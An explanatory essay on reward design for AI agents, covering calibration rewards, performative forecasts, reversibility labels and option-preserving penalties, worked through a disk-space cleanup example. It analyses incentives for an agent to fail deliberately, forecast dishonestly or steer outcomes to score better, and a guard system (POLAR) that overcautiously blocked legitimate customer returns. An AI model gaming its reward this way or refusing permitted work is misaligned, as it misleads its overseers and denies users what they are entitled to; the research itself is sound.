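When the weight w on prediction error is at most 1, the expected reward never falls as the chance of success p rises. When w is above 1, the expected reward is negative for every p between 0 and 1 − 1/w. At w = 3 that upper limit is 2/3, so a certain failure that the agent correctly predicts earns more, on average, than an attempt with a chance of success above 0 but below 2/3.

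The table applies the formula to the disk-space agent, which forecasts whether it will free the space.

| Course of action | Chance of success | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Back up first, then delete | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Ask the owner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

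At w = 3, the agent gains only slightly by asking the owner, and at w = 4, it scores higher by doing nothing and predicting failure.

A calibration term added for safety can make an agent less careful. In the first two rows, deleting at once scores higher than backing up by 0.05 with no calibration term, by 0.09 at w = 1 and by 0.18 at w = 3. The term favours the action whose success is most certain, which here is the reckless one. Without the term, backing up becomes the better choice when the catastrophe weight exceeds 2.5, because 2% of 2.5 equals the difference of 0.05. The weight has to exceed 4.6 at w = 1 and 8.9 at w = 3.

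The effect reverses if the agent forecasts the loss of data instead. Deleting at once then has an expected Brier penalty of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and backing up has none. At w = 3, the total is 0.89 for deleting at once and 0.90 for backing up, so backing up scores higher even without a catastrophe term, but only because the loss is uncertain. An agent that knew it was destroying the only copy, and forecast the loss with certainty, would incur no Brier penalty.

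A designer could remove the task term altogether. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tried this on a model already trained for accuracy. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy and its expected calibration error (ECE) both fell to zero.

A second version applied the calibration reward only to the words in which the model analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. These came after the answer, so the reward could not directly favour worse answers. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the ECE was 0.08. It is harder to separate forecasts from actions in this way for an agent, because the agent reads its earlier forecast at the next step, and the forecast can affect what it does.

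### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can reduce this penalty by changing the outcome it is predicting. The penalty disappears when either success or failure is certain, and because failure is usually easier to guarantee, the penalty can give the agent an incentive to fail deliberately.

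Work on forecasting has long set aside cases where the forecaster can influence the event. McCarthy explicitly assumed that the forecaster can't in his 1956 paper on scoring rules, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. When this assumption fails, a company that runs a prediction market on whether its product will be released successfully may give traders a reason to sabotage the release (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009).

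A forecast can change the outcome just by being published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after the forecaster announces it, and they use this as their standard of honesty. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts would be accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the penalties for 10% and 90% are equal, the score gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a bank run unlikely over the one that makes it likely.

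The best-scoring forecast is often dishonest. Suppose the owner of the disk helps more when the agent sounds hopeful, so that forecasting a success probability of q makes the real probability 0.15 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 30% is accurate. Under the Brier score alone, the expected penalty is 0.15 + 0.2q, so the agent does best by forecasting 0, although its real chance is then 15%. Adding the task term, as the RLCR reward does, makes the expected total 0.3q, so the agent does best by forecasting 100%, although its real chance is then 65%.

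Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, even when there is exactly one accurate forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at an extreme. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted was 0.10 on average. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

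One solution is to train the forecaster with updates that adjust the forecast while treating the outcome as given. The forecaster then has no incentive to steer events, and under suitable conditions it settles on an accurate forecast. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead reinforces whatever raised the score, including any effect the forecast had on the outcome.

Another option is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, such as the chance of losing data if the agent deletes at once and the chance if it backs up first. Boeken and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which then prevents them. The forecaster can be right only by giving separate forecasts with and without distancing.

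Conditional forecasts alone don't fix the incentive, because only the chosen action produces an outcome to score. Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this gives a forecaster a reason to steer the decision-maker towards the most predictable action. Hudson proposes making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, which removes that reason.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast q and the true probability p, which leaves out the p(1 − p) term. If the agent's environment can be reset, one way to do this is to run the same plan twice from the same state. If the two outcomes are a₁ and a₂, the product (q − a₁)(q − a₂) has an expected value of (q − p)². An honest forecast of a coin flip then scores as well as an honest forecast of certain failure, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose.

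### Predicting events the agent can't control

Designers can avoid the problem by training on events that the agent can't affect. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, distinguish tomorrow's weather, for which any proper scoring rule works, from a person's own future actions.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models this way. Each evening for eight days, the models searched the web and gave probabilities for 500 events due to resolve the next day, such as the highest temperature in a city. A day later, the system looked up the results, calculated a Brier reward and updated the models. Accuracy, Brier scores and expected calibration error generally improved over the eight days.

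Delaying the reward is useful for agents that delete things, because designers could in principle store attempts and train on losses that come to light only after a run has ended. But the system discarded any question it couldn't resolve on schedule, about 36% of them over five days. An agent trained on its own deletions under the same rule would never learn from a loss that took the owner a month to notice, so it would underestimate the risk of deleting.

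### Agents that forecast their own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* is the closest test of a calibration term on an acting agent. The agent works in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, it states its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, a Brier reward scores each of these forecasts against the outcome. The training is group-relative.

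The main experiment trained four agents on their own live attempts, each with a different version of the calibration reward. A fifth agent, the control, was rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format but not for accuracy. The control was needed because an agent might improve just by learning to fill in the confidence field properly.

| Measure | Untrained | Format reward only | Four calibration rewards |
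|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.561–0.657 |
| Task success | 0.201 | 0.188 | 0.189–0.203 |

The control's results barely changed, so the gains come from the calibration term. However, much of the fall in ECE comes from the agent learning how often it fails. The untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts run longer. Training lowered the average confidence to between 0.082 and 0.163. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had an ECE close to zero.

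The reward may cause some of the remaining error. Two of the four versions included a small bonus for confidence near 50%, which kept forecasts from clustering at 0 or 1. With that bonus added to the ordinary Brier reward, an agent certain of failure maximizes its reward by stating about a 14% chance of success. Those two versions ended with an ECE of about 0.11. The other two, which rewarded forecasts for differing from the group's average, ended at about 0.05. Each version had only one training run, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

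The AUROC is the better measure of whether the agent can tell success from failure, and it rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. Nearly all of that gain came from recognising which tasks were hard. Within the same task, the trained agents were no better than the untrained one at ranking successful attempts above failed ones, and no version met the criterion set in advance. In a second text world, training did improve this ranking in the first few steps, so the limit may not be general.

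The gap is serious for an agent that can do damage. The disk-space agent might learn that cleaning up shared servers often goes wrong, which would be a good reason to ask first. It might still fail to notice that the command it is about to run targets the wrong folder.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference to AUROC in a separate experiment on recorded attempts at online shopping. Six forms of calibration reward gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping margins of error, while the task reward alone gave 0.559. One of the six was the plain gap, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Its similar AUROC doesn't show that it's safe to use, because AUROC measures only the order of the forecasts, and an agent that halved every probability would get the same AUROC.

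### A good forecast of failure can prompt the wrong response

A designer might use the agent's forecasts to decide when to call for help, for example by alerting the owner whenever the stated chance of failure exceeds 70%. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this rule answers the wrong question. The forecast describes what will happen if the agent continues, while the decision depends on how much better things would go if someone stepped in. In symbols, the advantage of an intervention is

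τ = Q(intervene) − Q(continue)

where each Q is the expected value of what follows, including costs. A failure forecast carries information about only the second quantity.

Suppose the disk-space agent predicts an 80% chance of failure on each of two servers. The first server's owner is online and knows which files matter, so asking would solve the problem. The second server's owner left the company years ago, and nobody else can answer. Both forecasts may be perfectly accurate, but the agent should ask only about the first server. Recalibrating the forecasts can't distinguish the two cases, because it gives both the same new number.

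Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed ALFWorld attempts up to a chosen point, then separately tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They measured regret, the average shortfall from the best of the three options. Regret was 0.506 for a rule that used failure forecasts and 0.110 for a controller that learned from the results of the different options and could read the details of the attempt so far.

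That comparison changes several things at once. A stricter one kept the same inputs, learning method and decision rule, and changed only what the system learned to predict. Regret was 0.513 when it predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the value of intervening. Among the points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. A standard rescaling method cut the expected calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the agent's regret stayed at 0.318.

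The advantage also appeared in live use. On 300 new tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 taking over when called, the failure-based rule handed over 48% of attempts and had a 37% success rate. The controller trained on interventions handed over 35% and had a 45% success rate. Handing over every attempt gave a 40% success rate. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better-timed handovers from the benefit of quitting hopeless attempts sooner.

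The size of the benefit depends on how much the intervention can do. On two question-answering benchmarks, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, regret fell by just 0.029 and 0.019, and the second reduction could be due to chance.

This objection applies to using a failure forecast as an alarm, not to the case for honest forecasts. An agent choosing between deleting, backing up and asking still needs an accurate forecast for each option, and training it to make those forecasts requires data on the options it didn't choose. In ALFWorld, trying both continuing and intervening took about twice the resources of continuing alone, although in a separate test a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit. Collecting this data also requires an environment that a program can rewind, so a designer would have to use a copy of the disk, where deletions can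 be undone.

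## Judging whether an action can be undone

Designers who want to penalise irreversible actions can't identify them from the command alone. *PERMANENCE* (April 2026) is a small open-source training environment that Chanikya Nelapatla published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It simulates files, code repositories and databases, and the same command can be undone in one state but not in another.

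| Command | Recoverable (level R4) | Permanent loss (level R5) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder | A backup exists | No backup, the trash is off, and version control doesn't track the files |
| Overwrite a shared code history | Another copy of the repository still holds the overwritten work | No copy holds it |
| Drop a database table | An earlier snapshot exists | No snapshot exists |

The level can also change as the agent works. An edit to a database is at R2 while its transaction is open, because one command can cancel it. Once the transaction commits, the edit rises to R3 or R4, depending on the backups. An agent can also lower the level itself. In the disk-space example, backing up first removes the risk of loss because another copy exists when the agent deletes the data.

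*SafeAct-Env* (Chauhan and Patel, 2026) instead attaches the risk label to the action's name and hides the label from the agent. An irreversible action ends the attempt with a reward of −1, unless the agent first asks a human, which lowers the label to "risky" and removes the penalty. This gives the agent a sensible incentive to ask, but it confuses permission with reversibility, since a deletion is just as permanent when the owner has approved it.

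### Exact undo, compensation and no remedy

People often call an action reversible when they mean only that some remedy exists. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate the cases by sorting an agent's actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Creating a file and then deleting it leaves everything as it was.
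- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a second action can produce an acceptable result. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket and pay a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The order matters in the second class. Deleting a file reverses its creation, but creating a new file with the same name doesn't reverse a deletion, because the contents are still missing.

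When a user changes a request halfway through a task, the new version may conflict with something the agent has already done. Zhai and colleagues show that the consequences depend on the class of that action. An idempotent action can be abandoned without loss, and a reversible one requires only its inverse. A compensable action leaves a loss that no planning can avoid once the agent has acted, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives designers a reason to provide better tools, such as a booking service that allows cancellation, and to design workflows that leave irreversible steps until last.

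Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log that lists every deleted file may meet the first condition but not the second.

Disclosure fails the third condition. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, it can delete the message from the server and restore every file to its earlier state, but the recipients still know what they read. Remedies such as changing a leaked password can sometimes limit the damage, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, and they don't allow a deployment to lower that classification while the action remains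 a disclosure.

The line between reversible and irreversible actions is hard to draw because many routine changes send automatic notifications. Waghmare and Sufi ignore the notifications and classify these changes by whether someone can reverse the change itself. A reviewer who counted every notification as a disclosure would label many of the same tools more severely.

### Labels written in advance

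Declared labels are the simplest kind of estimate. Someone writes down each tool's class before the agent runs, and a program looks it up. Waghmare and Sufi use five levels, which the examples in the table apply to the disk-space task.

| Level | Meaning | Disk-space example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | List the files | Act |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
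| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Delete results that a program can recompute in an hour | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Delete a folder that only the IT department can restore | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Delete the only copy | Never act alone |

In this scale R4 is final, whereas in PERMANENCE it still leaves a way back.

The classifier takes a proposed tool call with its arguments and returns a level. It can lower a tool's base level for a narrow, harmless use, such as a preview that changes no files, and it assigns R4 to anything it doesn't recognise. Its registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. About 62% of the tools have a base level of R0 and 21% have R4.

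All 738 checks of the rules gave the expected level, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks confirm that the program follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right. Sufi also approved ratings for 148 tools, most of them proposed by an AI system. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's labels, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could carry out the recovery. One reviewer's AI-assisted ratings can't establish which label was correct, but they show how much a label depends on assumptions that aren't clear from the tool's name.

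MCP tools can also carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". These hints led to a different level for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, partly because they cannot express compensation and so never produce an R2.

Correct labels can save a lot of work, as Zhai and colleagues found with simulated office tasks of 12 to 15 steps. Partway through, the user made a request that contradicted something the agent had already done. One method used the labels to find the earliest conflicting action that had no exact inverse, rolled back to just before it, and continued from there. Another undid what it could and started again. Their results were rated similar in quality, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the first method threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the second.

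The tools in that experiment were already labeled, so it measured the value of correct labels but didn't test whether anyone could produce them. Zhai and colleagues also score each task by the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that if the share is 75%, at least a quarter of the agent's steps will have unavoidable negative effects. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For example, an agent with one tool for reading and one for deleting might read 99 times and delete once.

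### POLAR's search for an inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, estimate reversibility by looking for a way back. Their system takes in a proposed tool call, a handwritten set of rules about which tools undo which, and a record of the current state. Starting from the last proposed step and working backwards, it tries to assemble a sequence of inverse actions. It gives each step a score, φ, according to the kind of rule that matches:

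| Tier | What the rule states | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| T2 | The action is reversible under a stated condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an outside effect | 0 |

Here w is the rule writer's confidence, up to 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the system refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

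Suppose the disk-space agent plans to move a folder to the trash, which scores 1, and then uninstall a program. Reinstalling the program would lose a few settings, so with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, that step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, and the plan passes. If the agent adds a third step, emptying the trash, the plan's score falls to 0 and the system refuses it.

Taking the minimum score across steps prevents several easily reversed steps from offsetting an irreversible one, but it ignores small risks that add up. Ten steps that each score 0.85 get the same overall score as one. If those scores were independent chances of recovery, the chance of recovering from all ten steps would be only about 20%.

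Kang and colleagues tested the system with six language models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, the system raised average scores by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and lowered them by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, by as much as 0.24. Scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

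A flat ban on irreversible change would forbid ordinary tasks such as making an omelette. Similarly, the system often refused to process returns and exchanges of delivered goods because its rules listed them as having outside effects. With one model, it blocked returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, although customers legitimately ask for both.

The gains on the airline tasks may not come from the search for inverses. One variant of the system accepted only exact inverses (T1). The airline's rules contained none, so this variant acted almost like a ban on all changes. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The two are hard to rank because each variant had its own baseline run and the margins of error overlap, but the comparison gives no evidence that finding an inverse was better than refusing. Kang and colleagues also didn't run the inverse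 sequences to check that they worked, and they measured task scores, not how much harm the system prevented.

### Learning from the order of events

Handwritten rules cover only the tools that someone has described. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) instead presents a method that learns reversibility from an agent's experience. It defines an action's degree of reversibility, φ_K, as the best chance that any policy has of returning to the original state within K steps. Calculating this exactly would mean considering every possible way back.

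Precedence estimation is a shortcut for judging reversibility from the order in which states occur. A training program picks two observations from the same run, shuffles them, and trains a classifier to tell which came first, without human labels. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, so the classifier learns to order that pair confidently, and the method treats the change as irreversible. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so the classifier can only guess, and the method treats the change as reversible.

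For any action, let φ̄ be the average probability that the original state comes later than the state the action produces. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ_π / 2

where φ_π is the chance that the agent, following its current policy π, returns to the original state. If φ̄ is 0.01, that chance is at most 0.02. The guarantee works in only one direction, because a high φ̄ doesn't prove that the agent can return.

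It also concerns what the agent does, not what it could do. If the disk-space agent never opens the trash, every deletion in its records looks permanent, including those it could have reversed with one command. To rule out a return under any policy, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the agent tries every action with at least some probability ρ in every state. The bound then becomes

φ̄ ≥ (ρ^K / 2) · φ_K

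With ρ = 0.1 and K = 5, an action that the agent could certainly reverse might still have a φ̄ as low as 0.000005. A language-model agent has far more than ten possible commands at each step, so the bound guarantees very little for such an agent.

An agent can also make the opposite error and judge an irreversible action to be reversible. Suppose a program writes a new log file every night under the same name, and the agent sees only file names. The name disappears and reappears, so deleting the file looks reversible, although the old contents never come back.

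Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. The first, which fits into a composite reward, subtracts a penalty when a change looks too hard to reverse, so the agent can still make the change if the reward for the task is large enough. The second blocks such actions and makes the agent choose again until it picks one that looks reversible enough. Blocking is stricter, but it depends entirely on the accuracy of the estimate.

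Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the penalty with an agent that has to cross a field. It can take a longer grey path or walk on the grass, which leaves a permanent brown trail. An ordinary agent tended to cut across the grass, while the agent with the penalty tended to stay on the path without being told that the grass mattered. In other small synthetic tasks, the researchers trained agents that never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the task reward. These worlds are much simpler than a filesystem, and their agents could observe damage many times without real consequences. A classifier can't learn what happens before and after a deletion that nobody has tried.

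### Counting returns in toy worlds

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility by counting. After each action, their algorithm notes the state that the agent left and sets a deadline K steps later. The result y is 1 if the agent returns to that state by the deadline and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then updates its estimate Φ for that action in that state:

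Φ ← (1 − α)·Φ + α·y

With α = 0.01, as in their experiments, the estimate moves 1% of the way towards each new result. If the agent visits the state often enough, Φ approaches the actual chance of returning within K steps. The estimate then enters the reward as a penalty:

r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ)

With λ = 0.6, a step that normally earns −1 still earns −1 if the agent always returns, and −1.6 if it never does.

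The algorithm's second mechanism is called rollback. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the simulator puts the agent back where it was.

Sorstkins and colleagues tested both mechanisms in two standard toy worlds. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall, which returns it to the start. In Taxi, it collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid and loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. The baseline is ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state. The figures are per-run averages over 100,000 training runs.

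| Method | Falls in CliffWalking | Return in CliffWalking | Illegal actions in Taxi | Return in Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.033 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.069 | −567.1 |

The full method cut falls and illegal actions by more than 99%, but the penalty alone made results slightly worse, and rollback without the penalty scored better than the full method. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor results to how often these worlds reset the agent or leave it where it was. After a fall, the agent can walk back to any square, and an illegal pick-up leaves the taxi and passenger in place. These failures lose the agent a lot of reward but can be undone, so there is little irreversibility to penalize.

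Even the rollback results partly reflect how the experiment counted points. Each step in CliffWalking deducts 1 point, but the full method took an average of 182.9 steps and lost only 179.8 points, which would make sense if cancelled steps lose no points. In Taxi, the simulator cancelled 111.5 steps per run, close to the ordinary agent's 110.2 illegal actions. With rollback, the agent seems to have kept attempting illegal actions about as often, and the simulator erased them.

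An agent on a real computer has that protection only if someone has built it, for example with automatic snapshots of the disk. Counting returns would also be harder on a real computer. Agents constantly revisit the 48 states in CliffWalking and the 500 in Taxi, but a working computer almost never returns to exactly the same state, because its clocks and logs keep changing. Unless a designer chose which differences to ignore, Φ would fall towards zero for every action, including harmless ones.

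### Training a model to state the level

PERMANENCE has the language model itself judge whether an action can be undone. Before each action, the model outputs a reversibility level and a confidence, such as R2 with a confidence of 0.9 for a database snapshot. The simulator then computes the true level from the state of its simulated world and returns a reward. The model's forecast is close to the one the disk-space agent needs, since it concerns data loss rather than task success.

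Nelapatla trained a Llama 3.2 model for 1,200 episodes on one GPU, using a group-relative method. The project reports that the model scored 0.69 higher than a scripted baseline, answered correctly in all 24 valid held-out scenarios, and made no catastrophic misjudgments. The project page mentions a composable rubric but doesn't list the reward's components or weights, so readers can't tell from the results whether rewarding confidence helped.

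The result is encouraging for such a small project, but after 24 tests without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12% at the 95% confidence level. Comparing the trained model with a script also doesn't show how much training improved it. That would require testing the same model before training. The simulator always has a complete record of which backups exist, whereas an agent on a real server may have to find out.

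### Recovery that fails

Calling an action "reversible" predicts that a recovery will work, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several recoveries. In one test, an agent saved a copy of a text file before editing it, and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's work. When both edits touched the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

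They found similar problems in Git, a widely used version-control program. The documented command for undoing a commit, or saved set of changes, worked in ordinary cases, but if a merge was in progress, it lost the markers recording the merge. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started.

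A test that only compares the final state with the starting state would count that last recovery as a success. Designers therefore need to check that a recovery both removes the mistake and preserves legitimate work done since then.

Other failures come from dependencies that the label leaves out. For example, reopening a closed browser tab does not always restore unsaved text. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, unsaved text in a plain text box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor returned in none of them. No single label for "close tab" would therefore be right in every case. Similarly, POLAR may approve a call if its rules include a way to reverse the action but omit an irreversible effect of it. *EvoUndo* (2026) examines this problem in agents that change their own prompts and tools, where a change may be safe to reverse in the state where the agent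 made it but not in later states.

Recovery can also have a deadline. In PERMANENCE, abandoned work in a code repository is permanently lost when Git's record of earlier positions expires. Similarly, if a computer empties its trash after 30 days, a deleted file can be restored only until then. A useful label would therefore state how long recovery remains possible, and Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for this. The K in Φ also sets a time limit, but it counts the agent's own steps, which have little to do with when the owner will look for the file.

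### The cost of each kind of mistake

Wrongly labeling an action "reversible" can lead to permanent loss, which is worse than the wasted time that usually follows from the opposite error. In the disk-space example, an unnecessary backup lowers the task reward by 0.05 points on average. If destroying needed data loses 10 points, skipping a necessary backup loses 200 times as much as making an unnecessary one. The agent should then back up whenever the chance of destroying needed data exceeds 0.5%. Asking the owner subtracts 0.25 points, so it is better than deleting at once only when that chance exceeds 2.5%. At the example's actual risk of 2%, the agent should make a backup but doesn't need to ask. A two-valued label can't support that distinction, which is a good reason to have the agent state a probability.

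A single false "irreversible" label does little harm, but such labels can be very common. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their rules would have required the agent to ask for approval. Once the agent had read something, the rules treated sending data out as irreversible unless the destination was on an approved list. The rules would have caught all 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the responsible action. A simpler policy of asking before every change would have caught 18. The rules would have caught the other 11 only because they treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

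In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the same rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler policy. Only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Users who see that many requests may start approving them without reading, and then a correct warning may not prevent a loss. If a designer uses the same labels in a reward, the agent will also lose points for harmless actions wrongly labeled irreversible and escape the penalty for destructive shortcuts wrongly labeled reversible.

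## Rewarding the preservation of future options

The option term compares what someone could still achieve after an action with what they could have achieved otherwise, whereas a reversibility label describes only the action itself. A designer can therefore use the option term to penalise a deletion that rules out ten future uses more heavily than one that rules out a single use.

### Why an open option has value

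In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the underlying argument by studying irreversible decisions such as developing a natural area. They showed that a planner who compares only the expected benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily, because preserving also leaves time to learn more and decide later. This is true even if the planner is not averse to risk.

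Suppose clearing a directory is worth 3 points to its owner. There is a 20% chance that the owner will need the files next month, when they would be worth 10 points. Otherwise they are worthless. If the owner has to settle the matter today, deleting is worth 3 points and keeping the files for good is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so deleting looks better. But the owner can also keep the files for a month, at a cost of 0.5 points for the cramped disk, and then decide:

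0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.9 points

The chance to learn adds 1.4 points, so waiting a month is worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by less than that. The chance to learn adds nothing if the owner will know no more in a month than today, or if a backup lets the agent delete now and restore later.

For an AI agent, the uncertainty often concerns the goal itself. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch the agent act on it and correct their mistakes. The designers can fix the reward and try again if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but a corrected reward won't undo the damage if the robot breaks an expensive machine. Turner and colleagues propose keeping the agent able to pursue many arbitrary goals, because goals tend to depend on the same things. Breaking a vase,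 for instance, interferes with every goal that involves vases, including any the designers forgot to mention.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure options by counting the states that an agent can still reach. They first define the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y.

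Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states s in the sum. The agent receives its task reward minus β·d, where β is the weight.

A simpler measure, 1 − R(c; b), depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

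Suppose a disk holds two files, A and B, which the agent can delete but not restore. At the start, the agent can reach four states: both files, only A, only B, or neither. After it deletes A, two of these states are unreachable, so with γ = 1 the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. After it deletes both, three are unreachable and the penalty is 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

On a disk with many files, the first deletion adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second 1/4 and the tenth less than 0.001, so the penalty gives an agent that has already deleted nine files almost no reason to spare a tenth. The formula also gives equal weight to a thesis and a temporary file. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with human feedback, and measuring reachability only for a representative sample. Sampling or a similar shortcut is essential because a disk with 100 files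 has about 10³⁰ combinations of kept and deleted files.

A learned measure of distance can introduce another error. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) examines planners that score a possible future by its estimated time to the goal. If the distance measure is symmetric, the planner estimates that restoring a broken vase takes no longer than breaking it. The paper proves that an irreversible outcome can then add at most 3H to the estimated time, where H is the number of blocks of actions the planner looks ahead. With H = 5, a permanent dead end adds at most 15 blocks, even in an episode of a thousand blocks, so the planner may risk it to avoid a longer, safer route.

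### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, measures an agent's options in terms of goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The attainable value of goal i after action a, written Qᵢ(a), is the return the agent could expect if it took a and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

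PENALTY(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

SCALE = Σ Qᵢ(∅)

R_AUP = R − λ · PENALTY / SCALE

Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty independent of the auxiliary rewards' units, and λ is the penalty's weight. The table shows the calculation for three auxiliary goals in the disk-space example.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete at once | Back up first, then delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun last year's analysis | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 |
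| Send out the weekly report | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answer an auditor's question about old results | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Total change (PENALTY) | 0 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
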